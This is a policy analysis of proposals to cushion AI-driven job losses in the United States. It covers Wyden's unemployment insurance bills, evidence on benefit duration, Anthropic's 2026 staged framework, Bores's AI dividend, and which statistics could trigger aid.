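States that refused would put their employers' tax credit at risk. Employers owe a federal tax of 6% on the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, but receive a credit for most of it if the state's law meets federal standards. Losing the credit would raise the tax from $42 to $420 per worker a year.

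The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a jobseeker's allowance for people outside regular unemployment insurance, including gig workers. Wyden's 2025 bill, on which the new one builds, set the allowance at $250 a week. That is slightly more than the $1,000 a month in OpenResearch's cash trial, but recipients would have to look for work. *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*, from NELP, a workers' advocacy group that has also endorsed the new bill, lists recent graduates among those who would get the allowance. Few other American proposals offer anything to people whom firms never hired.

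A second new programme, Transition Wages, would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reported up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cited a Roll Call report that the support could last two years. Transition Wages is the only part of the package aimed at a particular cause of job loss. If officials had to establish that AI was responsible, they would face the same problem that slowed Trade Adjustment Assistance.

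The *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would extend benefits automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate reaches a threshold in either the state or the whole country. The table gives the schedule.

| Unemployment rate | Extra weeks | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 39 |
| 6.5% | 26 | 52 |
| 7.5% | 39 | 65 |
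| 8.5% | 52 | 78 |

Press accounts differ on the maximum length of benefits under the 2026 bill. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* described the bill as doubling benefits to 52 weeks in total. A total of 78 weeks seems likelier, because the bill keeps the 2025 section titles on triggers and extra weeks. The difference for a worker is half a year of benefits.

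The 2025 schedule drops the comparison with earlier years, and the federal government pays the whole cost. A separate trigger adds 13 weeks of benefits when national unemployment rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Workers could keep drawing their remaining extra weeks for six months after a trigger switched off.

The published text of the 2026 bill is still a draft, with blanks for the bill number and the committee's name. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee. Similar bills from 2023 and 2025 did not become law. If Congress does not pass this one before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

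### One clerk's benefits

Suppose an insurance clerk in Florida earned a steady $800 a week before being laid off. Half of that is $400, but Florida caps weekly benefits at $275. The bill would replace 75% of the clerk's former pay, or $600. If the state's average wage is $1,200 a week, the bill would require a maximum benefit of at least $800, so the clerk would get the full $600.

| | Weekly payment | Total at 4% unemployment | Total at 8.5% unemployment |
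|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2025 rules | $275 | $3,300 (12 weeks) | $5,225 (19 weeks) |
| The bill, if 52 weeks is the total | $600 | $15,600 (26 weeks) | $31,200 (52 weeks) |
| The bill, if 52 weeks are extra | $600 | $15,600 (26 weeks) | $46,800 (78 weeks) |

Florida adds a week of regular benefits for each half point of unemployment above 5%, so its second figure is higher. Extended Benefits could add nine and a half weeks, or about $2,600, if the insured unemployment rate reached the trigger.

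Under the bill, the clerk's total would be nearly five times as large at 4% unemployment, and about six or nine times as large at 8.5%, depending on how many weeks the top step provides. That top step would rarely apply nationally, because since the early 1980s unemployment has been that high only in 2009–11 and for a few months of 2020. For an accountant earning $90,000, the $800 maximum would replace about 46% of former pay, compared with 16% in Florida now.

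### Whether longer benefits keep people out of work

Most economists accept that people search less hard, or turn down more offers, when benefits last longer. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of benefits lengthened the average spell of unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. Andrew Johnston and Alexandre Mas studied Missouri, which suddenly cut 16 weeks of benefits in 2011, and estimated about 0.25 weeks. By these estimates, moving Florida from 12 to 26 weeks would keep a typical claimant out of work for about two to three and a half weeks longer. The higher weekly payment would probably add to that.

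The effect on national unemployment can be smaller, because when jobs are scarce, a job that one person turns down goes to someone else. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) measured this effect using errors in official unemployment estimates. Suppose two states both have true unemployment of 8.4%, but one is first estimated at 8.5%, enough to trigger extra weeks of benefits. Any later difference in employment between them is probably due to those extra weeks. The researchers concluded that lengthening benefits from 26 to 99 weeks after 2008 raised the unemployment rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

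Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues compared neighbouring counties across state borders and attributed most of the persistent rise in unemployment to the benefit extensions. Christopher Boone and colleagues made a similar comparison with different data and found little or no effect. The Missouri study is harder for supporters of the bill to dismiss, because total unemployment there fell by about as much as one would predict from the claimants' behaviour, even though jobs were scarce.

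The largest test came in 2020, when Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment payment. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. The three then worked with Fiona Greig and Daniel Sullivan, using bank records to follow people as this supplement ended and a later one of $300 began. Spending changed a great deal, but people found jobs at nearly the same rate, and the researchers estimated that the supplements reduced employment by less than 1%. Many of these people were waiting to be called back to their old jobs, and the virus was keeping others at home, so a permanent benefit might discourage work more.

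Ganong and Noel (2019) also found that spending on everyday goods and services fell by about 12% in the month benefits ended, although recipients had known the date for months. They calculated that extending benefits protects spending four times as well as raising the weekly amount. On that evidence, the longer duration matters more to Florida's unemployed than the increase from $275 to $600 a week.

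The bill's rules for part-time work could also leave people worse off when they earn more. States would have to ignore earnings up to a third of the weekly benefit, and could stop paying once someone earned as much as the benefit. If Florida did only this minimum, the clerk could earn $200 a week without losing any benefit, for a total of $800. Each further dollar earned would cut the benefit by a dollar, so the total would stay at $800 until earnings reached $600. The benefit would then end, and the clerk's income would fall by $200.

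### The computers that failed in 2020

Lawmakers had wanted to replace each worker's lost wage in full, but many state computer systems could not do the calculation, so Congress had little choice but to pay everyone the same $600. Some systems ran on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew it. Florida's newer system, which cost about $77 million, broke down so badly that the state handed out paper forms. Software problems therefore partly caused the overpayments that critics cite as proof of excessive generosity.

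People not covered by regular unemployment insurance often waited longest, because states had to build a separate programme for the self-employed from scratch. Criminals exploited the rush. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated fraud across the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion.

The bipartisan Senate Finance Committee (2024) framework on fraud described the system as hard for workers to access and vulnerable to fraud. Wyden and the committee's senior Republican, Mike Crapo, introduced a bill on administration that year, so the parties are probably closest on this part of the problem. Congress provided $2 billion to improve state systems in 2021 but took back half in 2023.

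An automatic rule removes the wait for legislation, but state offices still have to pay the claims. The jobseeker's allowance would need the kind of records on self-employed people and graduates that states lacked in 2020. Sweden's study grant was also short of caseworkers rather than money, so staff and software are the parts of this plan that most need to be in place beforehand.

### What it would cost, and who would pay

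In 2010, with unemployment near 10% and up to 99 weeks of benefits available, American governments spent about $160 billion on unemployment benefits. That is a twentieth of the yearly cost of the basic income, and most of the spending would stop when unemployment fell. The allowance would cost money even in good times. Three quarters of today's 6.9 million unemployed draw no regular benefits, and paying them all $250 a week would cost about $67 billion a year, more than regular insurance now does.

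States would have to fund the higher regular benefits themselves, mostly from payroll taxes on employers. Florida charges new firms 2.7% of the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, or $189 per worker a year. If costs tripled and the tax rose in proportion, firms would pay $378 more per worker each year, whether the worker earned $20,000 or $200,000. The tax would be largest relative to pay in low-paid jobs, unless the state taxed a larger part of each salary.

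States raise an employer's tax when its former workers claim benefits, which works like a very weak automation tax. A Florida firm that dismissed 300 of its 1,000 staff might see its rate rise from the minimum, 0.1%, to the maximum, 5.4%. It would pay $371 more a year for each of the remaining 700, or about $870 for each person dismissed, compared with the right charge of $15,750 in the layoff trap example. Firms can also lower their tax by contesting claims, an incentive the Economic Policy Institute wants to change. The 2025 bill barred states from charging employers for the extra weeks of benefits, even if they had laid people off in a slump.

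Wyden has drafted a separate excise tax on data-centre operators to help pay for aid to workers. It would put some of the cost on the industry behind the displacement. But it would fall on an input that other firms use, and Korinek and Lockwood would mostly reserve such taxes for when AI has taken over much more of the economy.

### If the jobs do not return

Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread job losses would need other responses as well. UI is designed for people who will go back to work, and even 78 weeks of benefits would only postpone the loss of income if there are too few jobs. It also does nothing about lower pay in the next job, which caused most of the Pennsylvania workers' losses.

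About 2 million Americans are already long-term unemployed, meaning they have been out of work for at least 27 weeks, which is past the limit on benefits even in states that pay for 26. *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026) reports that Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland has introduced a bill to create paid jobs for them. Public jobs cost more than benefits but do not run out after a set number of weeks.

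The extra weeks would also never start if job losses were too scattered to raise the unemployment rate much. Displaced workers would then get 26 weeks, like anyone else laid off when unemployment is low.

### Benefits run by unions

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting government-certified unions and other worker organisations run their own unemployment insurance funds, which would pay benefits, find people jobs and arrange retraining. Workers could choose one of these funds or the state's, and their payroll contributions would go to the fund they chose. Employers, workers and the federal government would finance the funds, which could charge members more for extra services.

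He also wants Congress to raise benefits and widen access, so his plan could supplement Wyden's. Its second purpose is to rebuild unions, whose members have fallen from about a third of the workforce in the 1950s to a tenth. Unions already run unemployment funds in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Belgium, which all have high union membership. In polling by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides.

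Letting contributions follow workers could weaken the state funds. Suppose 500 nurses and 500 clerks share a fund that pays $5,000 for each layoff, and 1% of the nurses and 5% of the clerks lose their jobs each year. Each worker pays $150 a year. If the nurses' union sets up its own fund, its members pay only $50, and the clerks' cost rises to $250. The government could prevent this by moving money from low-risk to high-risk funds, but it would have to estimate each group's risk, and measures of AI exposure don't predict it well.

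Union advisers may know a trade better than a state office, as with the "automation funds" of the 1960s, and laid-off workers may trust them more. But private offices, where much of the AI-exposed work is done, have few union members, so many displaced office workers might have no suitable fund to join. New funds would also need their own software and staff, and if they had to set these up during a wave of layoffs, they could repeat the failures of 2020.

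## Plans prepared in stages: Anthropic's 2026 framework and the alternatives

Senator Wyden's bill would link one benefit to the unemployment rate. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed linking a set of labour policies to it, with modest measures now and larger ones ready in case unemployment climbs. Other plans would take effect at different times or depend on different statistics. The choice of statistic matters because AI could remove a lot of work without raising unemployment much.

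### Three levels of unemployment

Anthropic (2026) begins with measures it recommends whatever happens. Statistical agencies would measure AI use more closely, and AI companies and other firms would have to report how they use AI and how it affects their staff. A small government unit would track the effects sector by sector and warn when a response was needed. States would replace unemployment insurance systems like those that failed in 2020. The other measures depend on how severe the disruption becomes.

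| Unemployment | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for everyone, wage insurance, training grants, easier entry to licensed occupations, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy staff |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment insurance with an automatic trigger, aid for the worst-hit industries, monthly payments to people who have used up their benefits or cannot find a first job |
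| Above historical peaks | Benefits that move towards a flat rate, more public spending on work such as care and teaching, and possibly a basic income, wealth funds and new taxes |

The monthly payments would reach graduates who had searched for some time without finding a job. Wyden's jobseeker's allowance would help the same people even if unemployment stayed below 10%. For the third level, Anthropic says it is not yet ready to recommend any particular tax or way of sharing the proceeds.

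### Why investment accounts come first

The federal government has begun opening investment accounts for newborns. Anthropic would extend them to young adults and to workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, and eventually to all working-age adults. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near term, but puts them in the first stage because savings take years to grow.

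If the government gave a 22-year-old $1,000 and it earned 5% a year above inflation, the account would hold about $1,280 after five years, $2,650 after 20 and $7,040 after 40. It would need $300,000 to pay out $1,000 a month at a 4% withdrawal rate. Even if AI shares returned 15% a year for 20 years, the $1,000 would grow to only about $16,400. Giving $1,000 to each of 270 million adults would cost $270 billion, so building accounts large enough to replace a wage would take decades.

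### Why some measures would end

Anthropic expects to phase out some of the early tools if conditions approach the third level, because those tools would strengthen a link between income and employment that society might then need to loosen. The tax credit for keeping staff looks like the clearest case. Suppose an insurer gets $10,000 a year to keep a claims handler whose work AI can do. If the handler moves to a new role within two years, the credit has prevented a damaging job loss. If no new role appears, the government pays every year for work AI could do, while a graduate the insurer never hired gets nothing.

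Anthropic also finds benefits based on former pay harder to justify when people have been out of work for years, so it would move the benefits of a former accountant and a former clerk towards the same amount. But it would keep wage insurance at the third level, with higher limits and longer payments.

### Limits on the pace of displacement

If disruption at the second level exceeded the economy's ability to adapt, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives that make firms displace workers more slowly. It does not say which ones it would choose. It wants the same rules for every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Voluntary pacts fail for the same reason in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of the layoff trap.

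Waiting for 10% unemployment would weaken such limits. About 10 million more people would be out of work by then than in November 2026, and the economists who favour slowing automation want to spread the change out from early on. Firms that expected the limits would also have a reason to automate before unemployment reached 10%. Once the limits applied, firms could still cut jobs by not replacing people who left, which would shift the harm to young people looking for a first job.

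### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects it wants governments to manage. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (Brookings, 2026) noted that when Anthropic published the framework, it was preparing for what could be one of the largest share offerings in history. It went public in November. Several of its proposals would help its business. Tax credits for keeping staff would subsidise companies that adopt AI. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and letting them hold shares in AI companies too, as Anthropic wants, would bring those companies new investors. The ideas likely to cost Anthropic most, such as levies on AI use, belong to the level that may never be reached.

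In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic offers to help pay for the responses it recommends. It has committed $200 million to research on public policies and $150 million to a fellowship for people early in their careers, together about $1.30 per American adult. These commitments don't make the proposals wrong. Much of the evidence behind the first two levels comes from independent economists, and Anthropic reports the disappointing wage insurance results from Canada and Germany alongside the good American ones.

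### Plans that would act before the losses

Two bipartisan bills in the Senate would mainly collect information. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, sponsored by the Republican Jim Banks, would make the Labor Department list at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and forecast their employment two, four and eight years ahead. Employers, who already have to give notice of mass layoffs, would also have to say whether AI was a substantial factor and estimate its share of the losses. PRIA's summary, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, puts the cost at about $53.5 million over five years, or 31 cents for each person in the labour force.

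The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Mark Warner, would require listed companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on AI's effect on their jobs. The reports would cover layoffs, hiring, retraining and positions left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Unveil Bill Requiring AI Layoff Reporting*. The bill is meant to count missing hires directly, but a firm that never planned to replace a retiring clerk may not consider the post unfilled.

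New York's experience suggests that employers may not report AI's role even in layoffs. The state began asking about AI on its layoff notices in 2025, and by that October no employer had named it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025). Nationally, the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 17,000 job losses that employers had attributed to AI or automation over the first nine months of the year. Some companies fear a public backlash, while others may want to show shareholders that their AI spending has paid off, so employers could either understate or overstate AI's role.

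Neither bill has become law. The Clarity Act was still in committee in June 2026, and the PREPARE Act got a Senate hearing in July.

In *AI Disruption Plan*, written for the think tank Third Way, Horwitz and Moller (2026) propose changing training and the safety net now. They expect AI to disrupt work as electricity and computers did, without permanent job loss. They want AI lessons in every public school, many more apprenticeships, a national minimum for unemployment benefits, and wage insurance for older workers who lose pay because of AI. They would tax investment income more like wages, which they estimate would raise about $40 billion a year. They would also end the rule that cancels tax on gains when an owner dies, which could raise another $20 billion. The combined revenue would cover wage insurance several times over, even if displacement were four times today's level, but only a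 small part of a basic income.

Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, also favours acting now, arguing that uncertainty about the speed and scale of AI job losses does not excuse failing to pass policies that can help workers today. One reason is that, as Equitable Growth's *What happens to U.S. workers without access to Unemployment Insurance* warns, millions of workers whom AI may affect will be unable to get benefits without new legislation.

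### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

The Brookings report sorts policies by what they do. Brakes slow automation, for example by requiring a person to make certain decisions. Steers encourage employers to use AI in ways that help workers, or encourage people to train for safer occupations such as nursing. Buffers, including unemployment insurance and retraining, reduce the harm from job loss. Shifts would change the role of paid work through a shorter week or public ownership of AI wealth. The scheme has no timetable, but it helps show which types of policy a plan lacks. Third Way's plan, for example, has buffers and steers but no brakes.

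Of the policies proposed, limits on automation have advanced furthest, through state laws. Illinois has barred AI from replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals. Several states have followed California in requiring human judgment when algorithms affect decisions such as health insurance benefits. These laws protect patients and students as much as workers, and they do nothing for accountants or clerks. Broader measures have often failed. Governors in California and Colorado vetoed bills that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles.

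Denmark already has the kind of buffers Brookings recommends. Danish firms can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, while the state provides generous unemployment support and active help finding work. The system does not depend on anyone predicting what will destroy jobs. But it relies on workers having other jobs to move to, and employment of young workers in several AI-exposed occupations has fallen in Denmark too.

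A job guarantee would offer public work to anyone who wanted it. It needs no trigger, since enrolment rises when people cannot find other work, and it would reach graduates with no work history. Its cost depends heavily on the wage. Average private-sector pay is about $68,000 a year, based on the hourly pay and working week in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Sperling would spend $75,000 per public job, and if most of that went on wages, many people would leave private jobs to apply. A lower wage would avoid this but replace less of a displaced professional's salary. None of the 2026 plans described here develops the idea in detail, although Senator Van Hollen's bill would create paid jobs for the long-term unemployed.

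### Bores's dividend

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an "AI dividend" in April 2026 while running for Congress. It would begin only if AI displaced many workers. Bores compared it to fire insurance in an interview for Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). The money would go to direct payments, training and AI oversight.

In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible triggers: a sustained fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, falling relative pay in affected industries, and rapid productivity growth from AI without matching job growth. He gives no numerical threshold for any of them.

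Part of the funding would come from warrants, which give the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and the government can buy 5% of it at a price that values the company at $3 trillion. If the company never passes $3 trillion, the warrants pay nothing. If it reaches $6 trillion, the government gains $150 billion (5% of the extra $3 trillion), or about $555 per adult. The government would get the money when AI companies do extremely well, which is when Bores expects workers to need it most. Bores would also tax AI use and reduce the tax deductions for investing in AI that replaces workers.

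Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed acting without waiting for a trigger. Under his plan, the government would take half the shares of any company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year, put them in a fund and pay Americans a 5% annual dividend, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026).

The AI industry split over Bores, mainly because he supports regulating AI. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that a group funded by investors in OpenAI spent more than $7 million against him, while groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million supporting him.

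### Testing the triggers on the November 2026 figures

In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0%, so only the first-level measures would apply under Anthropic's rule. The table starts from the November figures and shows what the rates would be if AI then eliminated two million jobs, depending on what the two million people did next.

| | Unemployment rate | Share of people 16 and over in the labour force | Share in work |
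|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 4.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |
| They look for work | 5.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% |
| They stop looking | 4.1% | 61.1% | 58.6% |
| They take lower-paid jobs | 4.0% | 61.8% | 59.3% |

Anthropic's main trigger is the unemployment rate, which counts jobless people only if they are looking for work. If ten million workers lost their jobs and all of them stopped looking, unemployment would still be only 4.3%. Anthropic also wants governments to watch the size of the labour force, underemployment, wages and the labour share, but it does not say how far any of these would have to move to justify the next level. The threshold for the top level, "historical peaks", is vague too. It could mean the nearly 15% of April 2020 or the roughly 25% of 1933, a difference of about 17 million people.

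Bores's first trigger would catch people who stop looking for work, but changes unrelated to job losses might also set it off. The share of people in the labour force fell from 62.5% to 61.8% in the year to November 2026, but it has barely changed since January, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics switched to new population estimates. An ageing population also lowers the rate. A rule that compared each month with the year before could have started payments this year because of a statistical revision.

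The pay trigger gives an equally doubtful signal. Hourly pay rose 3.0% over the year while prices rose about 3.7%, according to Rainey, so the average worker's real pay fell by about 0.7%. But payroll records show little difference in base pay between jobs exposed to AI and other jobs, so a test limited to affected industries would probably not have been met. The productivity trigger would require someone to establish how much of the growth came from AI, a kind of judgement that slowed Trade Adjustment Assistance.

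Both plans could fail to respond to a fall in hiring, since graduates who take shop work instead would set off neither trigger. If 500,000 other young people gave up looking for work, the share of people in the labour force would fall by less than 0.2 points, much less than it fell this year. Third Way's trigger is a spike in layoffs, so these young people would not count towards it at all.

The share of people in work would be a better trigger than either, because it falls by the same amount whether people who lose their jobs keep looking or give up. Governments could calculate it separately for each age group, so that an ageing population did not distort it and a fall among people in their early twenties stood out. It would still miss people who moved to worse jobs, though wage insurance can reach some of them without a trigger.

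A trigger can be more sensitive when a false alarm would do less harm. Thirteen extra weeks of unemployment benefits go only to people who are out of work and can end when the figures improve, so a sensitive trigger does little harm. One month of $1,000 payments to every adult would cost $270 billion, so a government should want several statistics to agree before starting them.

### Reasons to act early

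New programmes take years to set up. If Congress passed the PREPARE Act at the start of 2027, the rule on layoff notices would take effect in 2028, and the first figures on how workers move between jobs would be due in mid-2028. Those steps would only provide information about what was happening. Trade Adjustment Assistance, an earlier aid programme for workers, took seven years to help anyone.

Bores argues that it will also become harder to get companies to share their gains. In the warrant example, the government asks for a right that pays nothing unless the company triples in value. If it waited to make the same request until the company was worth $4 trillion, it would be asking the owners to give up $50 billion immediately, and they would be richer and better able to resist.

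Some of the harm also comes quickly. The displaced men in Pennsylvania faced their highest risk of death in the first year after losing their jobs. Aid that Congress designs after a wave of layoffs would reach the earliest victims only after that year had passed.

### Reasons to wait

Nobody knows yet who will need help. The Argument warns that a government might design support for early-career workers and then find that mid-career workers needed it instead. Employment has fallen mainly among the young so far, but that could change as AI improves. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* also expects uneven effects and prefers targeted, adaptable policies to sweeping intervention, though Sweden's study grant showed that targeting is hard.

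The losses may also be small. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* notes that the United States still has roughly as many vacancies as unemployed people, although it accepts that AI could affect far more tasks than earlier machines did. A government that spent money preparing for mass unemployment would probably have wasted it in every previous wave of automation.

AI may also spread slowly through the economy even if it improves quickly. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's abilities. An insurer may buy software that can handle claims and still need years to rewrite its procedures. If they are right, governments have more time than Bores thinks. But the three also want institutional reform and call society's resilience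 the most neglected defence against AI's risks, so their argument supports using the extra time rather than doing nothing.

### Which measures are useful in any case

The reasons for waiting apply most strongly to large permanent programmes and programmes aimed at one group, and much less to measures that would be useful in an ordinary recession.

| Measure | If AI displaces few people | If AI displaces many |
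|---|---|---|
| Better data | Shows that little more is needed | Shows who needs help |
| Better unemployment insurance systems | Faster payments and less fraud in any recession | Can deliver larger benefits |
| Automatic extra weeks of benefits | Cost little while unemployment is low | Start without a new vote |
| Wage insurance | Helps people displaced for any reason | Helps only those who find work |
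| Limits on displacement | Sacrifice output and protect few people | Buy time to adapt |
| Basic income | Costs trillions, mostly for people with jobs | Replaces some lost pay |

Better unemployment insurance systems would be worth having even without AI. If another emergency brought fraud on the pandemic's scale, at least $100 billion, and $2 billion of new software and staff prevented a tenth of it, the spending would pay for itself as long as the chance of such an emergency was above 20%. The spending would also speed up payments in milder recessions. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* adds that stronger social insurance makes it easier for people to leave bad jobs, whether or not AI made them bad.

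Investment accounts are harder to assign to a stage. If AI displaces few workers, the accounts still spread wealth more evenly, which some voters would want and others would not pay for. If AI displaces many, the accounts help only if the displacement is at least 20 years away and the deposits are far bigger than $1,000.
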